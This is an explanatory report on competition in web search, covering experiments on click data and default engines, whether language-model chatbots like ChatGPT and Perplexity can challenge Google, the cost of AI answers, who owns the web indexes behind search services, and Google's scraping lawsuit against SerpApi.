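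Klein and colleagues varied the amount of data directly. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz answered the same queries repeatedly, using from 0.1% to 100% of its click records, while its index and algorithm stayed fixed. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the top five results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

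The assessors also rated results from Google and Bing, using the same method. On popular queries the three engines were about equally good. On rare queries Google's quality fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a great deal, while Bing's stayed closer to Google's. The engines also have different indexes and algorithms, so this comparison alone would not prove that data caused the gap. The overnight experiment shows that data accounts for at least part of it, but not how much Cliqz would have improved with Google's records. Klein and colleagues also mention a randomised trial at a smaller Chinese engine that had been using the market leader's autocomplete service. Without that service, clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

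### Paying people to use Bing

Better results help a smaller engine only if people notice them. In spring 2024 Allcott and colleagues recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96% used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups and followed them for two months.

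A control group learned how to change its bookmarks, which does not affect search. Google users in a second group had to choose a default search engine and received help in setting it, and only 1.2% chose Bing. This is strong evidence that the trouble of changing a setting is not what keeps most people on Google. Bing users were less loyal when given the same choice, and Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8% to 18%.

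The researchers offered a third group money to use Bing for two weeks. Bing's share of searches reached 31% among those offered $1, 64% at $10 and 74% at $25. Many people therefore hardly care which engine they use, though about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. After the two weeks, everyone in this group made a free choice of engine, and a third of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing. Of the people who stayed with Bing, 66% said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

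Members of the fourth group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back. They still made 66% of their searches on Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who were still using it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or could not be bothered.

From these results the researchers estimated how many people use an engine that is not their browser's default:

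share = (1 − φ) × S(perceived quality gap − switching cost)

S is the fraction of attentive people who think the other engine is worth the trouble of switching, and φ is the fraction of people who never think about switching. φ is estimated at 34%, and the switching cost at less than one cent. S depends on how people perceive each engine's quality, and they may be wrong about an engine they have never used. A default can therefore protect Google by keeping people from finding out what Bing is like, even if they could easily switch.

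For some participants who accepted the $10 offer, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, putting the worst on each page first. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points. These participants rated Bing's links about the same as they had before trying it, so they had apparently expected results nearly that bad. The reversal lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 points, which can't be distinguished from chance in a sample of this size. The true effect could be as large as 9 points.

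The sample was younger, better educated and richer than American adults overall, and people who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to switch search engines for a dollar. The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may be harder. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google.

### More data or more exposure?

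Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate several changes to the American desktop market, with Google and Bing as the only choices. The last column of the table gives the average user's resulting gain or loss in money terms.

| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google gives Bing its search data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
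| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Everyone is attentive, well informed and free to switch | 75.8% | $5.92 |

Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most searches, but largely by leaving inattentive people with an engine they like less. A trial period followed by a choice would move 15 points without that harm. Habit and ignorance explain only part of Google's position. With both gone (last row), Google would still have three quarters of the market, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 6,330.

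The row on data sharing seems to contradict Klein and colleagues, who call shared data necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. The size of the engine partly explains the discrepancy. Bing already has a large stock of searches, so more data improves its results fairly little, whereas Cliqz still had much to gain from more data for most of its traffic. Shared data could therefore help a start-up a great deal even if it did very little for Microsoft, but the simulation doesn't include a start-up.

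The two groups also studied different steps of the tipping argument. Klein and colleagues measured how data improves results, but not whether better results attract users. The evidence for that second step is weak. Reversing Bing's results reduced clicks on the top link by 15.3 points but changed Bing's market share only slightly, if at all. Google's data would raise those clicks by 1.3 points, so data alone seems unlikely to bring many people to Bing. However, the experiment lasted only two months, and the simulation leaves out word of mouth, which might slowly build a better engine's reputation. It also leaves out changes in how much companies invest, which is how Prüfer and Schottmüller expect data sharing to work.

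Habit seems to be the larger obstacle for Bing, while smaller engines are also seriously held back by a lack of data. Allcott and colleagues note that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has described this combination as a "catch 22", because measures to change users' behaviour will not work well until rival engines have enough data to improve. A new engine would need enough data to answer rare queries and then a way to get people to try it, while Google spends $26 billion a year on default placements. Cliqz matched Google on popular queries in a blind test, but announced shortly afterwards that it was closing.

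## Do language models make it easier for new search services to compete?

Language models seem to help new search engines answer rare queries and attract users, which is the main reason to think search could become competitive again. Some parts of this argument have held up much better than others.

### The case for new competition

A new search service with a good language model may need fewer records of past searches. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a lawn weed that has purple flowers and smells of mint when mown. If nobody has typed those words before, no search engine has clicks on that query to learn from. A language model can infer that the plant is probably ground ivy, search for that name, and judge from the text of each page whether it explains how to remove the plant.

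Chatbots also gained users without the help of a default. By the end of 2024, more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT each day, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge Amit Mehta decided how to remedy Google's illegal monopoly in search. No major browser had ChatGPT as its default search engine at the time.

New search services can also raise money more easily than before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Mehta's court in 2023 that search was the "biggest no fly zone" for investors in Silicon Valley. This was a slight exaggeration, since Techdirt's *If It’s Impossible To Compete With Google, How Come New Search Engines Keep Launching?* counted about $100 million spent on two new engines, Neeva and Yep. But by spring 2025 OpenAI had announced that it was raising $40 billion, 400 times as much. Chatbot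 companies also sell subscriptions, whereas nearly all conventional search is free.

A new search service can pay to use another company's language model instead of training its own, or it can adapt a model released for others to build on, such as DeepSeek's. A Google executive testified that no model stays far ahead for long, because another company soon releases one that is slightly better. If so, a newcomer that pays for a model can choose among several good suppliers.

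Cheap access to models should also help specialised services. The venture capital firm USV expects AI search companies to appear in travel, books, fashion and second-hand goods. USV invests in search companies, including DuckDuckGo, so it has a stake in this prediction. A travel service would not be a general search engine, but it could weaken one by taking away queries that advertisers pay well for.

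Mehta drew on much of this in September 2025. He wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google, "both financially and technologically", than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This was one of his reasons for letting Google keep paying to be the default search engine. He was optimistic about what well-funded companies might do next, but found that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics".

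Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, gave him some grounds for it. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were the likely cause. He doubted that any existing search engine could replace Google as Safari's default, but said that an AI company with a larger index might. Apple had an interest in this view, because Google was paying it about $20 billion a year and Mehta was considering a ban on such payments.

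*AI-driven Search*, a mid-2025 paper from the think tank American Action Forum, went further than Mehta, concluding that Google's monopoly power no longer appeared durable and that lawmakers should be wary of new antitrust rules.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology-policy scholar, replied to Mehta in October 2025. He argued that chatbots grew out of search technology and that Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He therefore saw chatbots as a change in the format of search, one that Google was in an excellent position to dominate. He thought newcomers still faced six barriers: scale, distribution, defaults, feedback data, integration with other products, and licensed content.

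### Judging a page and finding it

Language models are good at interpreting queries and judging pages, but they can only judge pages that a search engine finds for them. Search companies decide which pages to crawl, and how often, partly from records of what people have searched for and clicked.

Google has far more records of users' searches than anyone else. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Mehta concluded that language models had reduced the need for user data but had not replaced it.

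OpenAI's experience supports him. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, estimated that a bit more than half of what its users want depends on long-tail queries. The company initially aimed to answer 80% of queries from its own index. The remaining 20% are much harder because they require obscure sources that OpenAI might not know exist.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share search data with rivals. According to PPC Land, the Commission praised the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and the French service Mistral Vibe, but found that Google's chatbots were better at searching for and retrieving web content. It attributed this lead to the data Google had collected through its search engine. Google's larger index and years of engineering could also explain part of the lead, and sharing click data would not give rivals either of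 these.

Kshirsagar argues that Google keeps learning from its users after a model's initial training. A rival that receives a copy of old search data does not get this continuous feedback.

ChatGPT now has its own stream of data from users, which weakens the objection. ChatGPT has six times the 200 million weekly users that Kshirsagar cited, and OpenAI learns from their follow-up questions and complaints where its answers fail. But it probably learns less about individual web pages than a search engine does, because ChatGPT's users seldom click through to them. If someone asks again about ground ivy, OpenAI can tell that the answer was poor but not which page would have been better.

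So the claim that models need less click data is partly right. It is more convincing for a newcomer that can rely on someone else's index than for one that wants to build its own.

### Getting people to use it

Kshirsagar thought habit would protect Google. To use Perplexity instead, a person has to know it exists, go to a different app or website, and remember to do so next time. He cited trial evidence that 95% of users never change their defaults. He also described ChatGPT as mainly a tool for writing, coding and creative work, and wrote that people might ask it to draft an email and then return to Google for the weather or a shop's opening hours.

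His description of ChatGPT is out of date. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT now gets about one search-like query for every five Google queries, so habit did not stop people from searching with it. People who keep a default are also not always stuck with it, since nearly all the Google users in Allcott and colleagues' study stayed with Google when they had to choose.

However, ChatGPT first attracted these users with things Google's search engine did not do, such as writing essays and fixing code, before it added web search in October 2024. A start-up that offers only search can't attract users this way, and it now has to draw people away from ChatGPT as well as Google.

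Better search quality may do little by itself to help a search engine compete with Google. Microsoft added language models to Bing and believed that it had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers. Mehta found that no new browser or phone company had made Bing its default as a result, and he knew of no gain in market share. Bing's share of search referrals has risen since, but only to about 5%.

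Kshirsagar's argument about distribution is better supported. Under a contract that took effect in January 2025, Google pays Samsung to install the Gemini app on phones and to have Gemini respond when the owner holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Samsung can receive a fixed monthly sum, a payment for each device and a share of Gemini's revenue, and it may also work with other AI companies. Under Perplexity's deal with Motorola, new phones also come with the Perplexity app, but it is not on the home screen and no spoken phrase opens it.

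Several critics of Mehta's decision expect such differences to persist. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports concern that Google will use its monopoly profits to outbid rivals for default positions. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that limiting the contracts to one year does not change Google's ability to win them or its incentive to bid. Mehta answered that AI companies now have money of their own. That may be true of OpenAI but is much less true of the smaller companies.

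Some newcomers have tried to reach users by owning a browser. Perplexity released Comet, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas. In August 2025 Perplexity also offered $34.5 billion for Google's Chrome, although investors valued Perplexity at only $18 billion, according to IMD's *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* (2025). Whatever its chances, the bid shows how highly Perplexity valued a browser where people already type their queries.

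Google has another advantage because Gemini can draw on a user's email, calendar and stored documents to suggest a meeting time or find a file from last week. Someone who switches from Google Search to another engine has one habit to change, but someone who relies on Gemini in this way would lose several useful features. This could become a strong reason to stay with Google, though Kshirsagar gives examples rather than measurements. OpenAI has a partial answer in its partnership with Apple, which began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024. But Apple controls when ChatGPT appears, and Kshirsagar notes that it appears only for certain kinds of question.

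### Neeva, Perplexity and ChatGPT

Neeva came closest to an old-fashioned challenge. It raised $40 million from the venture capital firms Sequoia and Greylock and promised not to track its users. Within three years it was answering most queries from its own index instead of Bing's results. The basic service was free, and Neeva hoped enough people would pay for a fuller one. Techdirt reported that it had half a million monthly users four months after its launch. Neeva was not the default on phones or in popular browsers, so it had to persuade each user to switch.

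Mehta concluded that Neeva had built its engine on AI technology but left the market because it could not compete without wider distribution. Neeva's exit is good evidence that a new search service needs more than money for an index and a subscription plan. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Neeva closed only six months after ChatGPT appeared, before most people were used to asking a chatbot for information.

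Perplexity, which started in August 2022, kept its costs down by spending $10 million on its index and adapting existing models instead of training its own. By late 2025, it also offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Visits to its website grew almost fivefold from 2023 to 2024. Most users paid nothing, and its income came from subscriptions and advertisements, including sponsored follow-up questions. In some cases it charged advertisers each time an advertisement appeared, whether or not anyone clicked, which suits a service whose users have less need to leave the page.

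Perplexity shows that a small company can now build a working search service cheaply. A Perplexity executive testified that a bigger index might improve its answers only "somewhat". This seems to contradict Cue and Turley, but the witnesses may have had different queries in mind. Perplexity does not specialise in navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website and make up nearly 12% of Google's total. A service can manage with a smaller index if people use it for a narrower range of queries.

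Perplexity remained small, though. Google estimated that it received 30 million queries a day in March 2025, about 0.2% as many as Google received. Investors raised their valuation of Perplexity from $1 billion in spring 2024 to $9 billion that December, so a lack of money does not obviously explain its small size, but it did lack a large established audience.

ChatGPT is the only one of the three to have reached a size comparable with Google's. OpenAI trains its own models but relied on other companies for the rest of what it needed, including computing from Microsoft and search results from other providers. Turley testified that problems with the quality of outside search providers led OpenAI to start building its own index, which he expected to take years. He said he would want to reconsider the strategy if the index could not stand on its own within five years.

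OpenAI also asked Google to supply search results for grounding, and Google refused, though it agreed to supply Meta. A new service can buy what it lacks only if the owner is willing to sell, and the owner has the least reason to sell to the rival that threatens it most.

ChatGPT's income comes from subscriptions, from software developers who pay to use OpenAI's models and, more recently, from advertising. In September 2025 OpenAI also began letting users buy some products without leaving the conversation. Most of the money in search comes from commercial queries, which people rarely put to chatbots in early 2025. Advertising makes ChatGPT a more direct competitor to Google, but it also gives OpenAI a motive to favour advertisers in its answers.

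### What an answer costs

An AI search service has to search an index, sometimes several times for one question, and also run a large model. The extra work costs money each time.

Google and OpenAI don't publish their cost per answer, but their totals allow a rough comparison. Google spent $8.4 billion on running its search engine in 2020 and reported five trillion searches a year in early 2025, which works out to about 0.17 cents a search. OpenAI's operating costs reportedly exceeded $5 billion in 2024, according to Kshirsagar, mostly for the computing behind ChatGPT's responses. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, or about 440 billion a year, which works out to about 1.1 cents a query.

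| | Google search | ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of answering | 0.17 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Advertising revenue | 5 cents | 0.1 cents |

The revenue row shows annualized revenue from late 2026 divided by the number of queries in 2025 (2.5 billion prompts a day for ChatGPT). Both services have grown since 2025, so the true revenue per query is probably lower.

On these figures, a ChatGPT prompt costs six or seven times as much as a Google search. The real difference could be smaller, because Google's costs have surely risen since 2020. If they have doubled, the ratio is a little over three. Many prompts also ask for code or long documents, which take more computing than a short factual answer. These uncertainties hardly affect the revenue gap, which is much wider. Google earns many times what a search costs, even including the half a cent or so per search that it pays for default positions.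 ChatGPT's advertising covers around a tenth of the estimated cost of answering.

Subscriptions can make up some of the difference. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and the average user sends 100 prompts in that time. At 1.1 cents per prompt, one subscription pays for about 18 people's answers, so roughly one user in 18 would have to subscribe just to cover the cost of answering. OpenAI also has to pay for training models, staff and building an index. Until advertising grows a great deal, investors have to cover part of the cost of free answers.

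Google can pay for its AI answers with search advertising revenue, while a newcomer without such income needs a wealthy backer. Kshirsagar puts the cost of training a leading model at between $100 million and $1 billion. Companies that adapt existing models avoid most of that cost, but they still have to pay for the computing needed to answer each query. Kshirsagar points to Stability AI and Inflection AI as companies that tried and failed to do without the backing of a large technology company.

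The newcomers' backers often compete in search. Microsoft, which owns Bing, financed OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Google has invested in Anthropic. Such deals help newcomers grow, but leave them partly dependent on companies whose businesses they threaten. Mehta was right that far more money is available than before, but much of it comes from companies that were already in the market.

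Content can be another large expense. Publishers increasingly want AI companies to pay for using their work, and Kshirsagar says the sums run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Google has more bargaining power because it also sends publishers much of their traffic. A publisher that demands too much may fear losing its place in Google's results or AI summaries, but it has little to lose by refusing Perplexity. OpenAI can afford to pay publishers and has signed deals with some. For a small company, the cost could cancel out much of what it saves by renting a model.

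### Several rivals or a new leader?

Google could lose its dominance without many companies sharing the market, because AI search could end up with a dominant company of its own. American Action Forum based its optimism partly on an estimate that ChatGPT had 80.1% of AI search in May 2025, while Google had 5.6%. This was a sign that Google could be beaten in a new market, but also that one company had quickly come to dominate it.

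Google's estimates for March 2025 show the same pattern. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI 200 million, Gemini 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. If these six had been the whole market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would have been

HHI = 70.8² + 11.8² + 8.3² + 4.4² + 2.9² + 1.8² ≈ 5,250

That is nearly three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The calculation includes prompts unrelated to search, but it shows that having six chatbots, several backed by large companies, was not enough to divide the market evenly.

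ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots has since narrowed, but much of the competition has come from Google's Gemini app. Google had the search engine, the phones and the income to recover from a slow start. Its recovery fits Kshirsagar's account better than Mehta's, but OpenAI's continued growth does not fit Kshirsagar's well.

AI search may not become as concentrated as conventional search did. The leading models are close in quality, and a search service that rents one can switch suppliers. People also divide their questions between services more than they used to. USV's forecaster keeps at least three search tabs open, and most Americans who use AI tools still use a conventional search engine. When people split their questions, each service can keep learning from them, so one service's lead in users is less likely to leave the others without data. IMD expects conventional and AI search to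 coexist, with more providers and more variety.

Other developments could push the market towards a single leader. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and has access to someone's email becomes harder to replace the longer they use it. Advertising revenue could again allow the largest services to outbid others for distribution. Kshirsagar saw two possible ways to avoid this outcome. Open models could make the underlying technology cheap for everyone, though they would not make it cheap to run the technology or reach users. Apple could build its own AI service into its devices, but he thought this might just create another closed system alongside Google's and Microsoft's.

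The evidence so far suggests that a few very large companies will provide search, rather than the half-dozen or more sites that did in the late 1990s. Language models enabled OpenAI to become a serious competitor to Google, which no conventional search company had managed in two decades, but they have not yet done the same for a company that set out to offer only search. If Google and OpenAI remain strong competitors, Apple would have two strong bidders to be Safari's default search engine, and Perplexity would have to outbid both.

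## How many independent indexes of the web lie behind the new services?

Most of Google's competitors rent at least some of their search results. Five companies run both a large general index and a public search engine built on it: Google, Microsoft, Brave, Yandex and Baidu. A few others, including OpenAI, have indexes that are smaller, newer or hard to observe from outside. Suppliers and customers often keep their contracts private, so some links between services and indexes are known only from court testimony or outside investigation.

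### Who crawls and who rents

People don't agree on how large an index must be to cover "the web". Brave (2026) puts its own at 40 billion pages, roughly 7% of Omidyar Network's estimate for Google's, and counts only its own, Google's and Bing's as large indexes in the West. Brave sells access to its index, so it benefits from a short list. But the blogger Seirdy, who tried to catalogue every engine with its own index, also found very few large ones. In that older survey, Google, Bing and Yandex dominated English-language search, and almost none of the many alternatives had their own results.

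Mojeek, founded in Brighton in 2004, is one of the exceptions. European Stack's *Independent search engine with its own crawler and no tracking* describes how it crawls the web and builds its index without help from Google or Microsoft. Exa, an American start-up that sells search to other companies' software, crawls a selected part of the web.

Kagi, an American search engine that charges a subscription and shows no advertisements, said in January 2026 that it combined its own small index with results licensed directly from Mojeek, Brave, Yandex and Apple. It had failed to agree terms with Google or Microsoft, so it also bought results from companies that copy search results pages, an arrangement it wants to end.

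In the table, a link is "confirmed" if the supplier, the customer or a court has named it publicly. It is "reported" if the evidence comes from journalists, outside analysts or a claim without named customers.

| Index owner | Confirmed users | Reported users |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Search, Gemini, Meta, Startpage | ChatGPT, Perplexity and Apple, through copied results |
| Microsoft | Bing, Copilot, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia, ChatGPT for business | ChatGPT for consumers |
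| Brave | Brave Search, Kagi, Snowflake, Cohere, Mistral | Most of the ten leading language models |
| Yandex | Yandex, Kagi | – |
| Baidu | Baidu | – |
| Mojeek | Mojeek, Kagi | – |
| Exa | Exa's own search site | Ecosia's AI summaries |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | – |
| OpenAI | – | ChatGPT |

Brave told MediaPost that its customers include Snowflake, Cohere and Mistral. Brave also made the claim about the ten leading models, but it didn't say which models it meant.

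### What ChatGPT searches

OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT search relies on its own crawler, Bing and content licensed from publishers. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI also used SerpApi, a company that automatically copies Google's results pages and sells the contents.

Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, found further evidence in the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser while writing an answer. From May 21 to July 21, 2026, this data included one of four source labels for each result. Rudzki identifies one label, "Labrador", as OpenAI's own index and the other three as outside scraping services. Labrador seems to be a family of indexes, with separate ones for news, shopping, medicine, law and other subjects.

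One of his colleagues tested the link to Google by choosing a website that received no visitors from search and asking ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's statistics for the site rose on those days. This is good evidence that some of ChatGPT's queries reach Google, but a test on one site cannot show how many. Rudzki also reports that Microsoft names ChatGPT as a user of Microsoft's Web IQ service, which supplies web content to language models.

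How much OpenAI's own index contributes is unclear. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, said in spring 2025, in trial testimony published by the US Department of Justice, that OpenAI was still far from its goal of answering 80% of queries itself. Rudzki, who works for Peec AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI search, reported that about 8% of chats in August 2026 were part of an experiment in which ChatGPT seemed to use OpenAI's product index ahead of scraped results. He had to infer what the experiment's labels meant, but his evidence makes it likely that ChatGPT now uses OpenAI's index for some queries and still depends on other providers for many.

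### Concentration by index

Services that share an index also share its weaknesses. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Copilot might not be able to search for a good pizza restaurant nearby if Bing had received few local queries. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is therefore worth calculating by owner of the web index as well as by consumer service.

The earlier example gave Google 76.3% of the market, ChatGPT 15.3%, Bing 4.2% and five small engines 0.85% each, for an HHI of about 6,070. If ChatGPT ran all its searches on Bing's index, the two would count as one supplier with 19.5%:

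HHI = 76.3² + 19.5² + 5 × 0.85² ≈ 6,200

If the five small engines used Bing's index too, Microsoft would supply everyone except Google:

HHI = 76.3² + 23.7² ≈ 6,380

The increases are small, even though both figures are hypothetical upper bounds on the effect of sharing Bing's index. They are upper bounds because ChatGPT has other sources, and two of the small engines, Yandex and Baidu, have their own indexes.

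Sharing Google's index would matter far more. If ChatGPT took all its results from scraped copies of Google's, and the small engines used only their own indexes, the HHI would be about 8,400. This is another extreme case, but the figure is higher than the 8,130 calculated earlier without ChatGPT. A successful new service can therefore make the supply of results more concentrated even if it makes search less concentrated for users.

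### Microsoft closes its public interface

Until 2025, a small company could buy Bing's results through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. According to Kagi, Microsoft did not let customers reorder the results or mix them with results from other sources, and in February 2023 it announced price rises of up to tenfold for some levels of service.

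On May 12, 2025, Microsoft notified customers that it would close the Bing Search APIs on August 11 and directed them to Grounding with Bing Search, part of its Azure cloud platform. PPC Land (2025) reported that the closure applied to all levels of service and put the extra cost of the replacement at between 40% and 483%.

The replacement is also a different product. The old API returned results that customers could display on their own search pages, whereas the new one feeds web content to a language model on Microsoft's platform, which writes an answer from it. That may suit someone building a chatbot but is of little use to a conventional search engine.

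Microsoft seems to have let its largest customers keep their access, since Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that DuckDuckGo and others of its size would not lose theirs. Smaller customers had to find another supplier or accept the new terms. Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily* describes Tavily, which sells search to AI developers but does not own the index it relies on. When a supplier like Microsoft withdraws, Tavily has to find a replacement or negotiate a new deal without interrupting its customers' services.

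Brave was well placed to gain from the closure of Bing's API. It says thousands of new users sign up for its own API each day and that the API handles billions of requests a week. Its head of advertising gave MediaPost a lower figure of several billion a month, which would be around 1% of Google's search volume. Brave's growth also coincided with a boom in AI software, so the closure can explain only part of it.

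Google is closing its nearest equivalent, the Custom Search API. The API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google offers a fuller API only to partners it has approved. It sells grounding to anyone who uses its cloud, but Kagi considers the price far too high for a search engine.

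| Supplier | Price per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| Google Custom Search, until January 2027 | $5 |
| Brave | $5 |
| SerpApi | $9–25 |
| Exa, estimated from Ecosia's bill | $20 |
| Google grounding | $35 |

The figure for Exa comes from Sacra's *Few Providers Will Dominate AI Search*, which reports that Ecosia sends Exa about 500,000 queries a day for its AI summaries and pays about $300,000 a month. That is about 2 cents a query, or $20 per 1,000. Google earns about $50 in advertising from 1,000 searches, enough to pay any price in the table. ChatGPT earns about $1 from 1,000 prompts, by the rough estimate given earlier. A free chatbot with similar advertising income could not afford even Brave's list price if it searched the web for every prompt.

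### Selling search to software

Many buyers in this market are building AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and looks up what it needs on the way. Exa's founders originally built a search engine for people and released it about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Developers building applications on language models then began asking for an API, Bryk recalled in the interview *Will Bryk, CEO of Exa, on building search for AI agents* (Asplund, 2024).

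Exa searches mainly by meaning. It converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the query and looks for the pages whose numbers are closest. Bryk's example is a search for "startups working on futuristic hardware". An engine that matches words will tend to find articles containing those words, whereas Exa tries to return the start-ups themselves. For a query such as "William Bryk LinkedIn", matching words works better, so Exa can do that too. (Bryk admits that his description of Google as a keyword engine is a simplification.)

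Brave begins with an ordinary search of its index. Brave says in a separate announcement that its system then opens the best pages, divides their text into short passages and ranks them. The customer's language model receives the most relevant passages in a compact form instead of whole pages.

Software can also use far more results than a person can. Sacra describes one Exa customer who runs 5,000 searches a day, collects 50,000 to 100,000 results, and values Exa mainly because a single query can return up to 10,000 pages with their full text. Agents can often wait longer than people, too. Bryk finds it odd that Google takes about 400 milliseconds to answer any query, whether it concerns a singer's boyfriend or ten years of ideas about a mathematical problem. He would let customers pay for a slower, more thorough search.

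Consumer defaults matter much less in this market. A developer can test several suppliers on the same queries and switch by changing some code, without persuading millions of people to form a new habit. Ecosia told Sacra that suppliers were converging in quality, which leaves them to compete on price and ease of use. However, cloud platforms may create a new kind of default. A company that builds its agents on Azure can add Microsoft's grounding more easily than it can sign a contract with a separate search company.

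Bryk nevertheless expected "a couple of winners, not a huge number". A larger search company can employ more researchers and buy more computing power to train better models, and only a company of that size may be able to discover some methods. Its cost per search also falls as it grows, as in consumer search. Bryk hopes Exa will be one of the winners, so he has reason to tell investors that the market will reward a few large companies.

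The learning effect may be weaker here than in consumer search. A supplier sees the queries an agent sends, but often not which results proved useful. Some customers also pay for a guarantee that the supplier will keep no record of their queries, which prevents it from learning from them later. If the learning effect is weaker, a leading supplier would find it harder to turn a small advantage into a monopoly, and a few large suppliers could coexist.

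Bryk's forecast depends on data remaining accessible. If large sites block general crawlers, he expects either specialised search tools for different kinds of content or partnerships between search companies and the sites. Wang and Bryk (2026) return to data access two years later in *Building Search for AI Agents with Exa CEO Will Bryk*, and also discuss the possibility that search will become a basic layer of an economy run partly by agents.

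### Crawling, permission and licences

Estimates of an index's cost depend on its purpose. Kagi says that Microsoft has spent roughly $100 billion on Bing over 20 years, which must include much more than crawling. Perplexity spent $10 million on its index. Exa keeps its costs down by indexing selectively. Bryk reckons that the web contains about 50 million companies, 200 million research papers, one to two billion people and a few hundred million news articles, and that a few billion pages can therefore cover most of what customers want. He thinks earlier start-ups were wrong to try to cover everything from the beginning.

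A selective index still goes out of date. Brave says it adds or refreshes more than 100 million pages a day. At 100 million a day, going through all 40 billion pages once would take 400 days, so Brave has to revisit some pages often and others rarely. People who use its browser can choose to contribute anonymous data about the pages they visit, which helps Brave find pages that people read. A company without a browser or many users has less of this data.

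A crawler that chooses pages poorly can waste many requests. Another of Rudzki's colleagues published a test site with a billion pages to see how many OpenAI would fetch. By early September 2026, its crawler had fetched 6 million and was making 35,000 requests an hour. At that rate, it would need more than three years to finish the site.

Site owners can also turn crawlers away, using a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. Berjon argues in *Fixing Search* that this gave publishers some power when several engines competed, because a publisher could exclude an engine that took too much and sent back too little traffic, and still get visitors from the others. Few publishers would exclude an engine that sends them most of their visitors. So when publishers tighten their rules, they are most likely to keep letting Google's crawler in, while a newcomer's is among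 the easiest to block.

Sites can now enforce their refusals more easily. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that use its network and introduced a "pay per crawl" scheme that lets owners set a price for each request. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, crawling an index of 40 billion pages once would cost $40 million, and refreshing 100 million pages a day would add $36.5 million a year. Many sites will never charge, but those that do are likely to have the content that search companies want most.

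Companies negotiate licences for some of the largest collections. By 2024 Condé Nast had an agreement with OpenAI, *Time* with Perplexity, Axel Springer with Microsoft and Reddit with Google. Google's deal with Reddit is reportedly worth about $60 million a year, six times what Perplexity spent on its whole index. It also requires Google to keep other companies from extracting Reddit's content and selling it. The licence is not exclusive, since OpenAI has one too, but a start-up would find it hard to pay even a fraction of that amount.

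### Lawsuits over copied results

Copying Google's results lets a company avoid most of these costs. SerpApi, which has about 42 employees and annual revenue of a few million dollars, sends Google automated queries that look like they come from ordinary users. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small test to the browser behind an unfamiliar query. A person's browser solves the test without the person noticing, but most automated systems fail. Google alleges that SerpApi solved the test legitimately once and shared the resulting pass with many other machines.

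In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi under Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works. Damages are at least $200 per violation. SerpApi calculated that it would owe $7.06 trillion based on Google's count of queries, which implies about 35 billion violations.

On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case. According to PPC Land, she gave two reasons. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and many results pages contain none, so she permanently barred claims over those pages. Other pages include licensed material, such as photographs in an information panel. For these, Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect their work, but it had not described the terms of its licences.

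Google tried again in August, citing its Reddit licence, two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy as proof of permission. The judge rejected all four on November 9. She gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint once more, or the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she has not ruled that scraping is lawful. She accepted that Google had the right to sue and that disguising automated queries can count as circumventing a technical protection. Google has so far failed to show that this protection covers somebody's copyrighted work with the owner's permission.

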